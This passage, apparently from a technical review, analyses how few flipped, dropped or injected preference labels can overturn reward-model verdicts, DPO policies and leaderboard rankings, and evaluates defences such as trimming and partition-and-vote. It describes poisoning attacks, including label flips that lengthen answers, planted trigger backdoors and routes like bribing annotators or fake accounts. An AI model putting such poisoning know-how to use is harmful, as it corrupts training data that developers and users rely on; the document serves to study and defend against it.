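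| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Reduction in flips | Length increase, original plan | Length increase, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
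| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The savings rise steadily with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, which had 3,820 comparisons including those held out for testing, the models had more features than training comparisons, and the method saved nothing.

However, the smaller set did not always have the same effect. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, it produced only half the original increase in length, so part of the 30% reduction came from a weaker attack. The two Llama models on HH-RLHF also showed smaller increases, but the results varied too much between runs to tell whether the difference was real. Rounding the fractional labels back to whole flips could explain some of the loss, and so could DPO changing the features during training.

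Even the largest reduction left about 5,600 flipped labels out of 160,800. That many were needed to approximate the result of one attack, and a smaller set of different flips might lengthen the answers just as much.

### A target reward or a single verdict

Reaching a specified reward usually takes more flips than reversing one verdict, because a target reward fixes the score gap between every pair of answers, while reversing a verdict only requires one gap to change sign. Swapping the scores of A and B takes ten flips, but making B score higher than A takes six. The attacker can aim for any reward that reverses the verdict, so a lower bound on the flips needed to reach one of those rewards is not a lower bound on the flips needed to reverse the verdict.

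Kusaka and colleagues prove that when two fixed sets of features can both represent the attacker's target, the attack never needs fewer flipped labels with the richer set. They suggest that rewards with more features are therefore more robust to flipped labels. But having more features can also make a single verdict easier to change.

Suppose annotators compared a correct answer with an incorrect one 1,000 times and preferred the correct one 800 times. If correctness is the reward's only feature, it takes 301 flips to make the reward score incorrect answers higher. Now add a feature that marks correct answers to arithmetic questions, and say that 20 of the comparisons were about arithmetic and the correct answer won 16 of them. The reward's ranking of arithmetic answers now depends only on those 20 comparisons, so seven flips reverse it. Reversing the ranking on every topic takes 302 flips,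 one more than without the extra feature.

A developer who wants a guarantee for one verdict can get it from the curvature. K flips shift the gradient by at most K·B, where B is now the length of the longest x_i. If the curvature of the total loss is at least m in every direction, the weights can't move further than K·B/m. A score gap s between two answers whose feature difference has length ‖c‖ therefore survives any set of fewer than

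s·m / (B·‖c‖)

flips. A penalty guarantees some curvature even in directions where the data provide none. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai tried a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 on a loss averaged over 160,000 comparisons, which contributes 160 to m for the total loss. If feature lists have length at most 1, then B and ‖c‖ are at most 2, and no set of fewer than 40 flips can reverse a score gap of 1. The true flip count is probably much higher, because the calculation ignores the curvature from the data and assumes that every flip pushes in the worst direction.

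The same paper divides the gradient shift by the curvature in this way to bound how far K flips can move the weights when training discards the comparisons with the longest flip vectors. Yang, Xu and Lai note that the curvature can be small, which makes the bound loose.

### When the whole network is trained

The identity at the start of this section holds only when the features stay fixed, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a reward model. When training changes the whole network, a flip still adds the score gap to the loss, but the gap is no longer linear in the weights. In an appendix to their first paper, Yang, Xu and Lai show that the flip then shifts the gradient by the gradient of the winner's score minus the gradient of the loser's score. This formula is exact at any given moment, but the shift changes as the network learns.

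With the weights held fixed, dropping a comparison still shifts the gradient by 1 − q_i times as much as flipping it. Predicting where training will end is difficult. A flip now changes the loss's curvature as well as its slope, and the loss may have many minima, so making the gradient zero at a target doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

A large network might memorize a flipped comparison and leave its other verdicts alone, or it might learn a feature that makes the flipped labels look consistent and apply that feature widely. Kusaka and colleagues analyze an extreme version of the second case, in which the network can reshape its features until the target reward is the only one left. An attacker then has to match a single sum instead of thousands, and the minimum number of flips can fall sharply. This gives a lower limit on the number of flips an attack needs, but they consider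 it too conservative to be realistic, because the network may be unable to learn such features and training may settle on a different reward.

Their DPO experiments suggest that the fixed-feature theory remains useful. They calculated the reduced sets of flips from each model's features before training, then trained the whole model, and the altered labels still made its answers longer in all six cases. But length is a broad, simple property, and the same calculation may fail for a verdict that depends on a few unusual comparisons. There is still no guarantee for rewards or policies that learn their own features, and Yang, Xu and Lai leave that to future work.

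## Searching real vote datasets for the few that decide a ranking

The influence formula can also be used to search a real dataset for the votes that a ranking depends on. Researchers have mostly done this with leaderboards, where the votes are public, fitting a Bradley-Terry model is fast, and refitting the same votes always gives the same scores.

### Replacing the search with a sort

Removing every possible pair of votes in turn and refitting the ranking each time would show whether any two votes decide it, but this takes too long. The Chatbot Arena dataset that Huang and colleagues studied has 57,477 votes, which form about 1.65 billion pairs. At one refit per second, testing them all would take 52 years. Testing every larger group of votes is impractical even on a smaller dataset. Vision Arena, where people vote on answers to questions about images, has 29,845 votes, and there are about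 10^96 ways to choose 28 of them.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, replaced this search with a sort. They define the maximum influence perturbation as the largest change that anyone can make to a result by dropping at most a given fraction of the data. Their approximation to it takes four steps:

1. Fit the model to all the data, with a weight of 1 on each data point.
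2. Calculate each point's influence score, the rate at which the result changes as that point's weight changes.
3. Treat the effects as additive. Dropping a point sets its weight to 0, so the predicted effect of dropping several points is the sum of their separate effects, and the worst set of K points is simply the K points at the top of the sorted list.
4. Drop those points and refit exactly.

One example is a trial in Mexico that gave some of 16,500 households better access to small loans. The estimated effect on household profit was a loss of $4.55 per fortnight, with a standard error of $5.88. According to the influence scores, dropping one particular household would raise the estimate by $4.95, to a gain of $0.40, and the refit confirmed this. Dropping 15 households produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03.

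For a leaderboard, the result to test is the score gap between two models. Huang and colleagues start with the closest pair that has one model inside the top k and one outside it, then try pairs with wider gaps until they find one they can reverse. On about 50,000 votes, checking both the top place and the top five took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

The exact refit verifies any reversal the search finds, and it confirmed a new leader in all nine datasets that Huang and colleagues tested. A failed search does not rule out a reversal, because votes that don't look influential individually can have a large effect together, a problem statisticians call masking.

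The assumption that effects add up can also fail badly for strong preferences. If D beat C by 99 to 1 and E beat C by 96 to 4, dropping E's four losses puts E ahead of D. But summing the influence scores of those four drops gives a change of only 1.0, while the gap between D and E is 1.42. A search that relies on these sums would therefore also drop 42 of D's wins and report 46 drops instead of 4.

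### Signal, noise and sample size

Broderick and colleagues also worked out what makes a result fragile. Let Δ be the change that would overturn the conclusion, which for a ranking is the score gap. Let σ be the noise, meaning the standard error of the gap multiplied by √N, so that it doesn't shrink as votes accumulate. Under the approximation, dropping a fraction α of the data can overturn the conclusion when

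Δ/σ ≤ T(α).

T(α) is the total influence of the worst fraction α of the votes, in units of σ. It depends mainly on α and never exceeds √(α(1−α)). For α = 1%, this limit is 0.0995, and T(α) is 0.0266 if the influence scores are normally distributed.

With a single pair, the criterion matches the margin count. If A wins 51% of its comparisons with B, the gap is 0.04 and the noise is about 2, so the ratio is 0.02. All of A's wins have the same influence, so T(α) nearly equals α. Dropping about 2% of the comparisons, all of them wins for A, therefore removes the lead.

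A significance test compares the same ratio with 1.96/√N, which falls toward zero as N grows because chance errors average out. T(α) does not fall, because 1% of a larger dataset contains more votes to drop. With 57,477 votes, the significance threshold is 0.0082, less than a third of the 0.0266 threshold for dropping 1% of votes. If the influence scores are roughly normal, dropping the worst 1% can therefore reverse a lead of more than six standard errors.

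Collecting more votes of the same kind therefore doesn't eliminate fragility, but a wider gap or less noisy votes would help. Fragility also doesn't mean that the model is wrong or that the data contain outliers, since Broderick and colleagues found it in simulations where the model was exactly right. In economics, they reversed some well-known results by dropping less than 1% of the data, while other results held after they dropped 5% or even 10%.

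Under this criterion, a finding that two items do not differ significantly is always fragile in a large enough dataset, because dropping a small fixed fraction of the data can make their gap significant.

### Nine rankings

Huang and colleagues applied the method to seven sets of votes on language models and two sets of sports results. Webdev Arena compares how well models build web pages, and Search Arena compares models that can search the web. MT-bench uses 80 prepared questions. The last column of the table refers to a ranking that allows ties, which matters for an objection discussed below.

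| Dataset | Judges | Drops that change the top place | Share of the data | Drops that change the tied top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.0035% | 29 |
| NBA basketball | none | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% | not reported |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% | 125 |
| Webdev Arena | public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 160 |
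| Search Arena | public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench | AI | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% | 40 |
| ATP tennis | none | 6 of 278 | 2.16% | not reported |
| MT-bench | experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% | 92 |

Every count is an upper limit, because the search may have missed a smaller set of votes. The Chatbot Arena counts are also upper limits on the number of flips needed. The votes that Huang and colleagues dropped there were all clear wins or losses for one of the two models that swapped places, and reversing such a vote moves the gap between the models at least as far as dropping it. Two flips would therefore be enough to change the leader.

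In the human data from Chatbot Arena, it took dropping 29 votes to change the top three models, three to change the top five, and only one to change the top ten or the top twenty. For the top ten, that vote was a win for Gemini Pro, in 10th place, over Mixtral, in 11th. The number of votes needed depends on the gap between the models on either side of the cutoff. That gap can be narrow anywhere on the list, so the top place isn't especially fragile.

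The sports results suggest that the problem isn't limited to language models or human taste. In basketball, 17 of nearly 110,000 games determine which of 50 teams ranks first, even though each game has an objective winner. Changing the tennis ranking takes a much larger share of the data, 2.16%, but that is only six matches.

Neither human nor AI votes consistently produced the more fragile ranking. On Chatbot Arena, the ranking from human votes was slightly more fragile at every cutoff except the top three. On MT-bench, the ranking from AI votes was more fragile at every cutoff tested. Two benchmarks, with different numbers of human and AI votes, are too little evidence for a general rule.

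### The two votes that decided Chatbot Arena

In both decisive votes, the runner-up, a version of GPT-4, lost to a much weaker model. One user had asked how to write Python classes that others could install, and preferred an answer from Vicuna-13b that broke off mid-sentence. The other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV, and preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B that had little to do with C++. When Huang and colleagues gave both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it rated GPT-4's answer clearly better each time.

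The Bradley-Terry fit ignores the text of the answers, so any other loss by the runner-up to the same two models would have had exactly the same influence. A search that drops votes also tends to pick out upsets, even when every user has voted carefully. If a weak model has a 5% chance of beating a strong one, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that it will sometimes win. The search therefore doesn't show that two careless users decided the ranking.

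For the same reason, a leaderboard's operator shouldn't delete votes just because they are influential. Removing the runner-up's most surprising losses while keeping everyone else's would favor the runner-up. The votes are worth inspecting, but the operator should remove them only if there is other evidence that they are bad, and should apply the same standard to every model.

### Why MT-bench is more stable

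MT-bench was the only language-model benchmark for which the search found no 1% of votes whose removal changed the top-ranked model. Huang and colleagues suggest this is due to its questions, which its designers wrote to separate strong models from weak ones, and to its 58 expert annotators, most of them graduate students. Both could plausibly raise the signal-to-noise ratio of the votes.

However, MT-bench also covers only six models, while the Chatbot Arena dataset covers 64. The average model takes part in a third of the expert votes on MT-bench, or about 1,120, and in about 3% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, or 1,800. The 92 drops on MT-bench are 8% of the average model's votes, and the two drops on Chatbot Arena are 0.1%. By this measure, MT-bench looks about 74 times as robust, compared with nearly 790 times when the drops are a share of all votes, so the small number of models accounts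 for roughly a factor of ten.

Differences in score gaps probably explain much of the remaining difference. The scores of six models can easily be further apart than those of 64, and Huang and colleagues found across their datasets that reversing pairs with wider gaps required dropping a larger share of the votes.

The AI votes on MT-bench cover the same questions and models as the human votes but involve no experts, and changing the leader still took 1.67% of them, so expert annotators can't be the whole explanation. The questions, the gaps between models and the small number of models could each still play a part. Ranking six widely spaced models using only their Chatbot Arena votes would be one way to separate these explanations. If that ranking were about as robust as MT-bench's, neither experts nor special questions would be needed to explain the difference.

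### Are near-ties the whole story?

If the two leading models are practically tied, a few votes should be enough to swap them, and that isn't alarming. Huang and colleagues largely agree that near-ties are why so few votes can change the leader. When they removed every vote involving the runner-up on Chatbot Arena, the number of votes they had to drop to unseat the leader rose from 2 to 38, and it rose to 63 when they removed the models in second to fifth place.

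In another experiment, they dropped a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes in each of 100 trials, and the same model stayed on top in only 77. Dropping a random 1% typically moves a score gap by about a tenth of its standard error. A new leader in 23% of trials therefore implies an original lead of only about 0.07 standard errors, which is no evidence that one model was better than the other.

In the other eight datasets, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials. This is weak evidence that the lead is secure, because a lead of just 0.3 standard errors would usually pass the same test.

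A ranking that already allows for near-ties tests the objection better. Chatbot Arena publishes one based on bootstrap intervals. To compute an interval, analysts resample the votes at random many times, refit the scores each time, and take the range that contains 95% of a model's scores. One model ranks below another only if its whole interval lies below the other's, so models that are hard to distinguish share a place. If near-ties were the only problem, the group in first place should be hard to change.

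Changing which models are in the group is usually harder than swapping the top two, but not by enough to make the group secure. On Chatbot Arena, the number of votes that must be dropped rises from 2 to 29, which is still only 0.05% of the votes, and on Vision Arena it rises from 28 to 125. On Search Arena it falls from 61 to 25. Changing the group can be easier because it only requires any one model to join or leave.

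Still, these results answer only part of the objection. On Chatbot Arena, Vision Arena and Search Arena, dropping votes brought another model into the first-place group, which is a milder change than overtaking the leader. Intervals also create a new cutoff, whether two of them overlap, and in a crowded field some model is likely to be close to it. Condon and colleagues' objection to the fragility index's threshold applies here too.

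Webdev Arena might have supplied a stronger counterexample. Its leader was alone in first place even in the interval ranking, and dropping 160 votes ended that. But dropping only 18 votes supposedly puts the same leader behind the runner-up. Any drops that swap two models' scores must also make their intervals overlap, so those 18 should have been enough to end its sole hold on first place. Either the search that found 160 missed a much smaller set, or one of the counts is wrong.

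The objection therefore holds for Chatbot Arena's top two, and the interval results don't overturn it. They do show that when models are declared tied, the fragile part of the ranking becomes the edge of the tied group. A swap between nearly equal models matters little to someone choosing a model, but it matters more to a developer who advertises first place or to anyone who treats the printed order as a measurement.

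### Added and random votes

Other studies try to move a chosen model several places, which takes far more votes than swapping the two neighbors with the closest scores. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) added simulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones. With 20,000 added votes, or 1.2% of the total, the best strategies raised a model by about ten places on average. According to the abstract, hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, presumably by fewer places.

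In one of their tests, the target rose five or six places even though none of the added votes involved it. When Huang and colleagues dropped votes instead, every swap on Chatbot Arena depended on votes involving at least one of the two models that changed places.

Random votes also change models' ranks, though in no particular direction. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, gave random labels to 10% of the votes in the same Chatbot Arena dataset that Huang and colleagues used, and followed three models. One rose five places, one fell five, and one stayed in 21st place. The model that rose fell two places when only 5% of the votes were random, so these moves look like chance changes in order among closely ranked models.

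*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, used about 100,000 votes from LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, covering 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 votes raised one model by 20 places and 23 models by more than ten. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. Models already in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had more votes.

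The number of rivals within 50 points above a model best predicted how far it could rise, which supports the near-tie explanation. Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, as the signal-to-noise criterion implies. However, for datasets larger than the original, they resampled the existing votes. This keeps the models' win rates about the same, so proportional growth was almost guaranteed in those cases.

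### What carries over to reward models

A linear reward is a logistic regression, so the method and the criterion apply to it directly. In the earlier example of a reward with 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of a score gap was about 0.2. A gap of 1 is therefore five standard errors and would pass any ordinary significance test. The noise σ is 0.2 × √10,000 = 20, so the ratio of the gap to the noise is 1/20 = 0.05. If the influence scores are roughly normal, T(α) reaches 0.05 when α is about 2%, so dropping about 200 well-chosen comparisons would reverse the verdict.

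If most comparisons divide annotators almost evenly, flipping a label shifts the gap about twice as much as dropping the comparison, and about 90 flips would reverse it. With a million comparisons, the same gap would be 50 standard errors wide, but flipping only about 1% of the labels would still reverse it.

The leaderboard percentages don't carry over to reward models. The 0.0035% figure describes two models that were nearly tied, whereas a reward model's scores for a correct sum and an incorrect one need not be close. A policy that picks the best of several hundred answers is a closer parallel, since the highest-scoring few will often be nearly tied. Swapping two good answers does little harm, but the danger is greater when one of the nearly tied answers is bad and the reward model has overrated it.

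A successful search gives less certainty with a neural reward model, because retraining alone can change a close verdict. An auditor would have to retrain several times with the selected comparisons and several times without them. Each run takes far more compute than a Bradley-Terry refit, although the influence scores would keep the number of candidate sets small.

Nobody appears to have published a search for the smallest set of comparisons that decides one verdict of a neural reward model. In the nearest work, *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. They estimated how each comparison affected the model's loss on 100 validation pairs, dropped the 10% that seemed most harmful, and retrained. Accuracy on new pairs rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically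 significant.

The reverse experiment is more relevant to an audit, because overturning a correct verdict means removing the comparisons that support it. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias dropped the 30% of comparisons that their influence scores ranked as most helpful, accuracy fell to about 56%. Dropping the top 30% picked by a cruder method, which ignores the curvature of the loss, reduced accuracy to chance. For a network, the influence ranking may therefore miss many of the comparisons that matter most.

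*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) develops a faster way to estimate influence for large reward models, again measuring it on a small validation set. If that set contained only one pair of answers, the same calculation would rank comparisons by their effect on a single verdict, and one would then only need to drop or flip the top ones and retrain. Yang, Xu and Lai look for the smallest set of flips that leads DPO to a target policy, rather than the smallest set that changes a single verdict.

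Average accuracy is a poor substitute for this kind of audit. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping 10% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, yet 11% of the reward model's preferences flipped. Presumably many wrong verdicts became right while a similar number of right ones became wrong, and some may have changed because the model was trained again. The experiment swapped thousands of labels at once, so it doesn't show how few would have been enough to flip any one preference.

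## Poisoned preference data and defences against it

A search for influential comparisons shows which labels a verdict depends on. An attacker who knows which labels matter must also be able to change them, and the people who handle preference data differ greatly in how much of it they can access.

### Who can alter the labels

Annotators can reverse only the labels on the pairs they receive. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) write in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that an attacker could sign up on a crowdwork site such as Mechanical Turk, get hired through an outsourcing firm, or bribe existing annotators. When developers train on feedback from a product's users, an attacker could open fake accounts or use malware to vote from other people's devices.

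A contractor who compiles the labels, or the publisher of an open dataset, has much more freedom. Either could wait until the honest annotators have finished, look through every comparison, flip the labels that matter most and even rewrite the answers.

Wu and colleagues point to an open safety dataset in which about 330,000 question-answer pairs came from only 70 annotators, so four malicious ones could corrupt nearly 6% of it. That percentage overstates their power over any one verdict. If the verdict depends on 90 comparisons and annotators receive pairs at random, the four would label about five of them, whereas the dataset's publisher could change all 90.

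Sabotaged labels are hard to spot because honest annotators are inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that people often change their own choices within days, so a surprising label is poor evidence of bad intent.

### What poisoning experiments have found

Some attackers only flip labels, while others add or rewrite answers, which gives them more ways to influence training. Some experiments measure the effect on the reward model, and others measure the effect on the policy. A changed reward model doesn't always change the policy, so results for one don't automatically apply to the other.

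In the most recent experiments, Yang, Xu and Lai flipped 48,000 of 160,000 comparisons (30%) from Stanford Human Preferences and trained a simple DPO policy on fixed text features. Flips aimed at a particular target moved the policy about seven times as far from the clean result as the same number of random flips, by a measure explained below. The researchers describe an attack of this size as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what happens in practice.

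In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) repeated an attack from PoisonBench, an earlier benchmark. The attack changes the text of answers so that the trained model brings up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. They altered 10% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and trained three small language models with DPO. With Tesla as the subject, the attack succeeded in 49% of tests on OLMo-1B but 13% on Gemma2-2B.

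Earlier, *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attack called RankPoison could use flips alone to make a model's answers longer, and so more expensive to produce, without weakening its safety training. A developer who tested only for harmful answers would have missed it. The RankPoison figures in the table come from the runs in which Kusaka and colleagues flipped the original 5% of labels.

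Two other early attacks did more than flip labels, so neither can show how many existing labels an attacker would need to flip. According to Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, and *Best-of-Venom* (2024) injected new preference pairs.

| Experiment | Model | Comparisons | Altered | Outcome |
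|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026 | linear policy, DPO | 160,000 | 48,000 flips (30%) | policy moved seven times as far as with random flips |
| Ghitu and Wicker, 2026 | three models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, DPO | HH-RLHF | text of 10% of pairs | attack succeeded in 3% to 49% of tests |
| RankPoison, run by Kusaka and colleagues | three models, DPO | 160,800 | 8,040 flips (5%) | answers 55% to 163% longer |
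| RankPoison, run by Kusaka and colleagues | the same three models, DPO | 73,907 | 3,695 flips (5%) | answers 25% to 44% longer |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA-7B reward model | 30,000 | 90 flips (0.3%) | lowest-scoring answer rose to the top |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | policy trained with RLHF | 30,000 | 300 flips (1%) | policy chose the target answer 93% of the time |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | policy trained with RLHF | 30,000 | 1,500 flips (5%) | policy chose the target answer 99% of the time |

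Wu and colleagues flipped 90 comparisons to promote the answer that the clean reward model scored lowest. After the flips, it outscored essentially every other answer. They attribute the size of the effect to repetition in the dataset. It contains many identical or similar answers to a limited set of prompts, so a small group of labels can determine how the model scores all of them.

The researchers ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost. They chose the policy's target at random rather than using the worst answer, so the increase from 90 flips to 300 doesn't measure how much harder a policy is to change than a reward. Without an attack, the policy chose the target less than 1% of the time.

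Rewards in other settings were harder to corrupt. In two of three simulated robot tasks, flipping 10% of the labels ranked the worst outcome above only slightly more than half of the alternatives. On Amazon product reviews, the attack had to flip 5% of the labels to succeed completely against a small neural reward and 10% against a linear one. In all these settings, small attacks only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary test pairs, so a routine accuracy check would be unlikely to reveal them.

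### A fixed number or a fixed share

Would 90 flips still be enough in a dataset of three million comparisons? The best-known theoretical result on this question concerns injected data. Nika and colleagues study an attacker who adds invented comparisons to n clean ones, and assume that the attacker can write answers with any desired difference in features. For a linear reward with target weights w and a penalty of strength λ on large weights, they prove that the attacker needs to add no more than about

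(λ‖w‖² + 2n‖w‖) / 0.28

comparisons. This limit grows in proportion to n, but it is an upper limit. If w has length 1, the formula allows for more than seven times as many injected comparisons as clean ones, so it does not rule out much smaller attacks.

For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a minimum number of poisoned comparisons, but it drops by one for each of the n clean comparisons. With a penalty of 1 and target weights 10 units from the starting point, the minimum is roughly 360 − n, so it guarantees nothing once there are about 360 clean comparisons.

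Yang, Xu and Lai nevertheless cite this work as showing that an attacker must add data in proportion to the clean dataset. The theorems don't establish that, but a short argument supports it when the target contradicts the clean data. At the target weights, the clean comparisons still pull the fit back toward the original result. If the developer doubles the dataset with similar comparisons, that pull doubles. If feature lists have bounded length, one injected or flipped comparison can offset only a limited amount of the pull, so both kinds of attack need about twice as many changes.

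Adding comparisons raises the number of flips an attacker needs only if the new comparisons are of the same kind as those being attacked. In the earlier example with an arithmetic feature, the verdict on arithmetic answers depended on 20 comparisons, and seven flips reversed it. Adding a million comparisons on other subjects would leave that number at seven, while adding more arithmetic comparisons with the same majority would raise it. An attack's success therefore depends on the share of relevant comparisons it flips, and the number of flips needed may stay fixed as the rest of the dataset grows.

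Wu and colleagues' result may be a case of this, because the flips worked through a small group of similar answers. A test would be to plant the same 90 flips in the full version of their dataset, which is about eleven times as large, and see whether the target still rises to the top. The experiments in the table vary the share of altered data within a dataset, and comparing different datasets also changes the prompts and answers.

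### Trimming the comparisons with the largest impact

Flipping a label in linear DPO shifts the gradient by β times the feature difference between the two answers. A developer can calculate the size of that shift before training. The size is the same whichever answer the label favours, so an attacker can't disguise it by flipping the label. Yang, Xu and Lai use it as an impact score and propose two defences.

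Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. It doesn't try to identify which labels are false. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives the one with rank r, for r up to K, a weight of

exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ).

In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000, so the highest-scoring comparison kept 9% of its weight and the 48,000th kept nearly all of its weight. The top 48,000 comparisons kept about 38% of their weight on average.

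Of the 160,000 pairs in that dataset, 35,256 had an impact score of zero, so their labels couldn't affect the policy. This is probably because the feature extractor read only the first 256 tokens of the prompt and answer combined. If a long prompt filled that space, the extractor would produce the same features for both answers.

For Trim-K, Yang, Xu and Lai bound the difference between the gradient on the trimmed, attacked data and the gradient on all the clean data. Let N be the number of comparisons, S the sum of the K scores removed, and δ the highest score that remains. The difference is at most

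(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first term accounts for the clean information that trimming discards, and the second accounts for flips that survive trimming. With no defence, K flips can shift the gradient by at most S/N, which is smaller than the first term alone. The formula therefore gives a weaker guarantee than an equally simple bound for ordinary DPO.

For example, suppose K is 30% of the data, the trimmed comparisons have scores of 1 and the rest have scores of 0.1. Trimming lowers the maximum effect of surviving flips from 0.30 to 0.04, but the allowance for discarded data adds 0.33. A tighter version of the bound replaces this allowance with the actual change that trimming causes on clean data, but calculating that change requires the clean labels. Yang, Xu and Lai warn that the theorem doesn't rank the methods, so the case for trimming depends on the experiments.

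The table below gives their results with 48,000 flips. For each policy, they measured how far its probabilities over 100 candidate answers diverged from those of a policy trained with DPO on the clean data. Zero means identical probabilities. The penalty in three of the rows keeps the weights close to their starting point.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Targeted flips |
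|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K does best when the attacker flips exactly the comparisons it removes. It then removes all 48,000 flips, and the remaining divergence of 0.018 comes from losing 30% of the data. The divergence is the same when nobody attacks and the developer trims 48,000 comparisons anyway. Soft-Trim-K has a lower divergence on clean data, at 0.007.

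Against targeted flips, both methods do worse than plain DPO unless the developer adds the penalty. Trimming removed the 48,000 comparisons with the highest scores, which included only 42% of the flipped ones. About 27,800 flips remained among the other 112,000 comparisons, so the share of false labels fell only from 30% to 25%. Trimming also removed about 27,800 genuine comparisons, including many that would have strongly counteracted the attack.

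Most of the improvement in the last column comes from the penalty, which lowers DPO's divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Trimming then reduces it by another 9%. But the penalty alone causes a divergence of 0.069 on clean data, because it also makes the policy learn less from honest labels. The noise correction of Chowdhury and colleagues works best against random flips but makes a targeted attack much more damaging.

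Yang, Xu and Lai tested the defence against attacks of different sizes by varying the share of targeted flips in 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. With 20% or 30% of the labels flipped, trimming with the penalty gave a policy closer to the clean result than plain DPO did. With 5% flipped, its policy diverged from the clean result at least about twice as much as plain DPO's on all three datasets. RankPoison lengthened answers with 5% of the labels flipped, so on this evidence the defence could do more harm than good against an attack of that size.

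The developer also has to choose K without knowing how many labels are false. Yang, Xu and Lai tried selecting it by comparing each policy with one trained on clean data, which a developer under attack wouldn't have. The guarantee requires K to be at least the true number of flips, but even with the clean comparison, only 15 of 36 selections were that large. Without the penalty, the best choice was usually not to trim.

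There is little evidence yet on how well these defences work for policies that learn their own features. In a small test with eight hidden units and 30% of the labels flipped, trimming alone raised the divergence from 0.213 to 0.297. Trimming with the penalty lowered it to 0.115, compared with 0.141 for the penalty alone. Recalculating the impact scores during training helped slightly. These figures measure closeness to a policy trained on clean data, not the quality of the answers.

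### Partition and vote

Another defence limits the influence of any one label. The developer divides the comparisons into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and combines their outputs by vote, so a changed comparison can affect only one model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) traces this approach to Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020, and describes a related method that trains the models on random subsamples.

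Suppose 50 reward models vote on two answers and A wins 40 to 10. In the worst case, corrupting one part moves one vote from A to B and reduces A's lead by 2. After 14 corrupted parts, A still leads at least 26 to 24, whichever parts the attacker chose. A 15th could produce a tie. In general, a lead of at least 2k + 1 votes certifies the verdict against changes to any k parts.

The certificate holds for neural networks as well as linear rewards because it doesn't depend on how a model responds to its data. It also covers rewritten answers and any number of changed comparisons within a part. This generality makes it pessimistic, since it has to allow for the possibility that one flip controls an entire model.

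The certificate can be very pessimistic, as a linear reward with 100 features and 100,000 comparisons shows. By the approximations used earlier, a score gap of 0.38 would typically produce a vote of about 40 to 10 among 50 models. The certificate proves that no 14 flips can reverse that vote. For a single reward fitted to all 100,000 comparisons, the influence approximation suggests, without proof, that reversing the same gap would take about 300 flips.

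#### The cost in accuracy

Each model learns from much less data. In this example, the typical error in a score gap is 0.06 for a single model trained on all the comparisons and 0.45 for a model trained on a fiftieth of them. Voting averages out most of the extra error. When the true gap is only 0.06, the single model picks the better answer about 84% of the time and the vote about 79%, and the difference almost disappears when the gap is large.

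Neural rewards may lose more because each model learns its features from fewer examples. Aouad and colleagues found that the gain from a reward model grows roughly as √(log M) with M comparisons. If that holds for smaller datasets, a model trained on 6,000 comparisons would gain about 17% less than one trained on 300,000. A vote among 50 such models might recover some of that loss.

Ghitu and Wicker tested a more extreme split on a different task, choosing the right software tool. They trained 500 models on 100 examples each, and the models' vote was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. A version that used less compute by training only the last three layers reached 54%. Models can therefore still learn something useful from very small parts of the data. The accuracy lost by splitting would be the gap between 67% and the accuracy of one model trained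 on all 50,000 examples.

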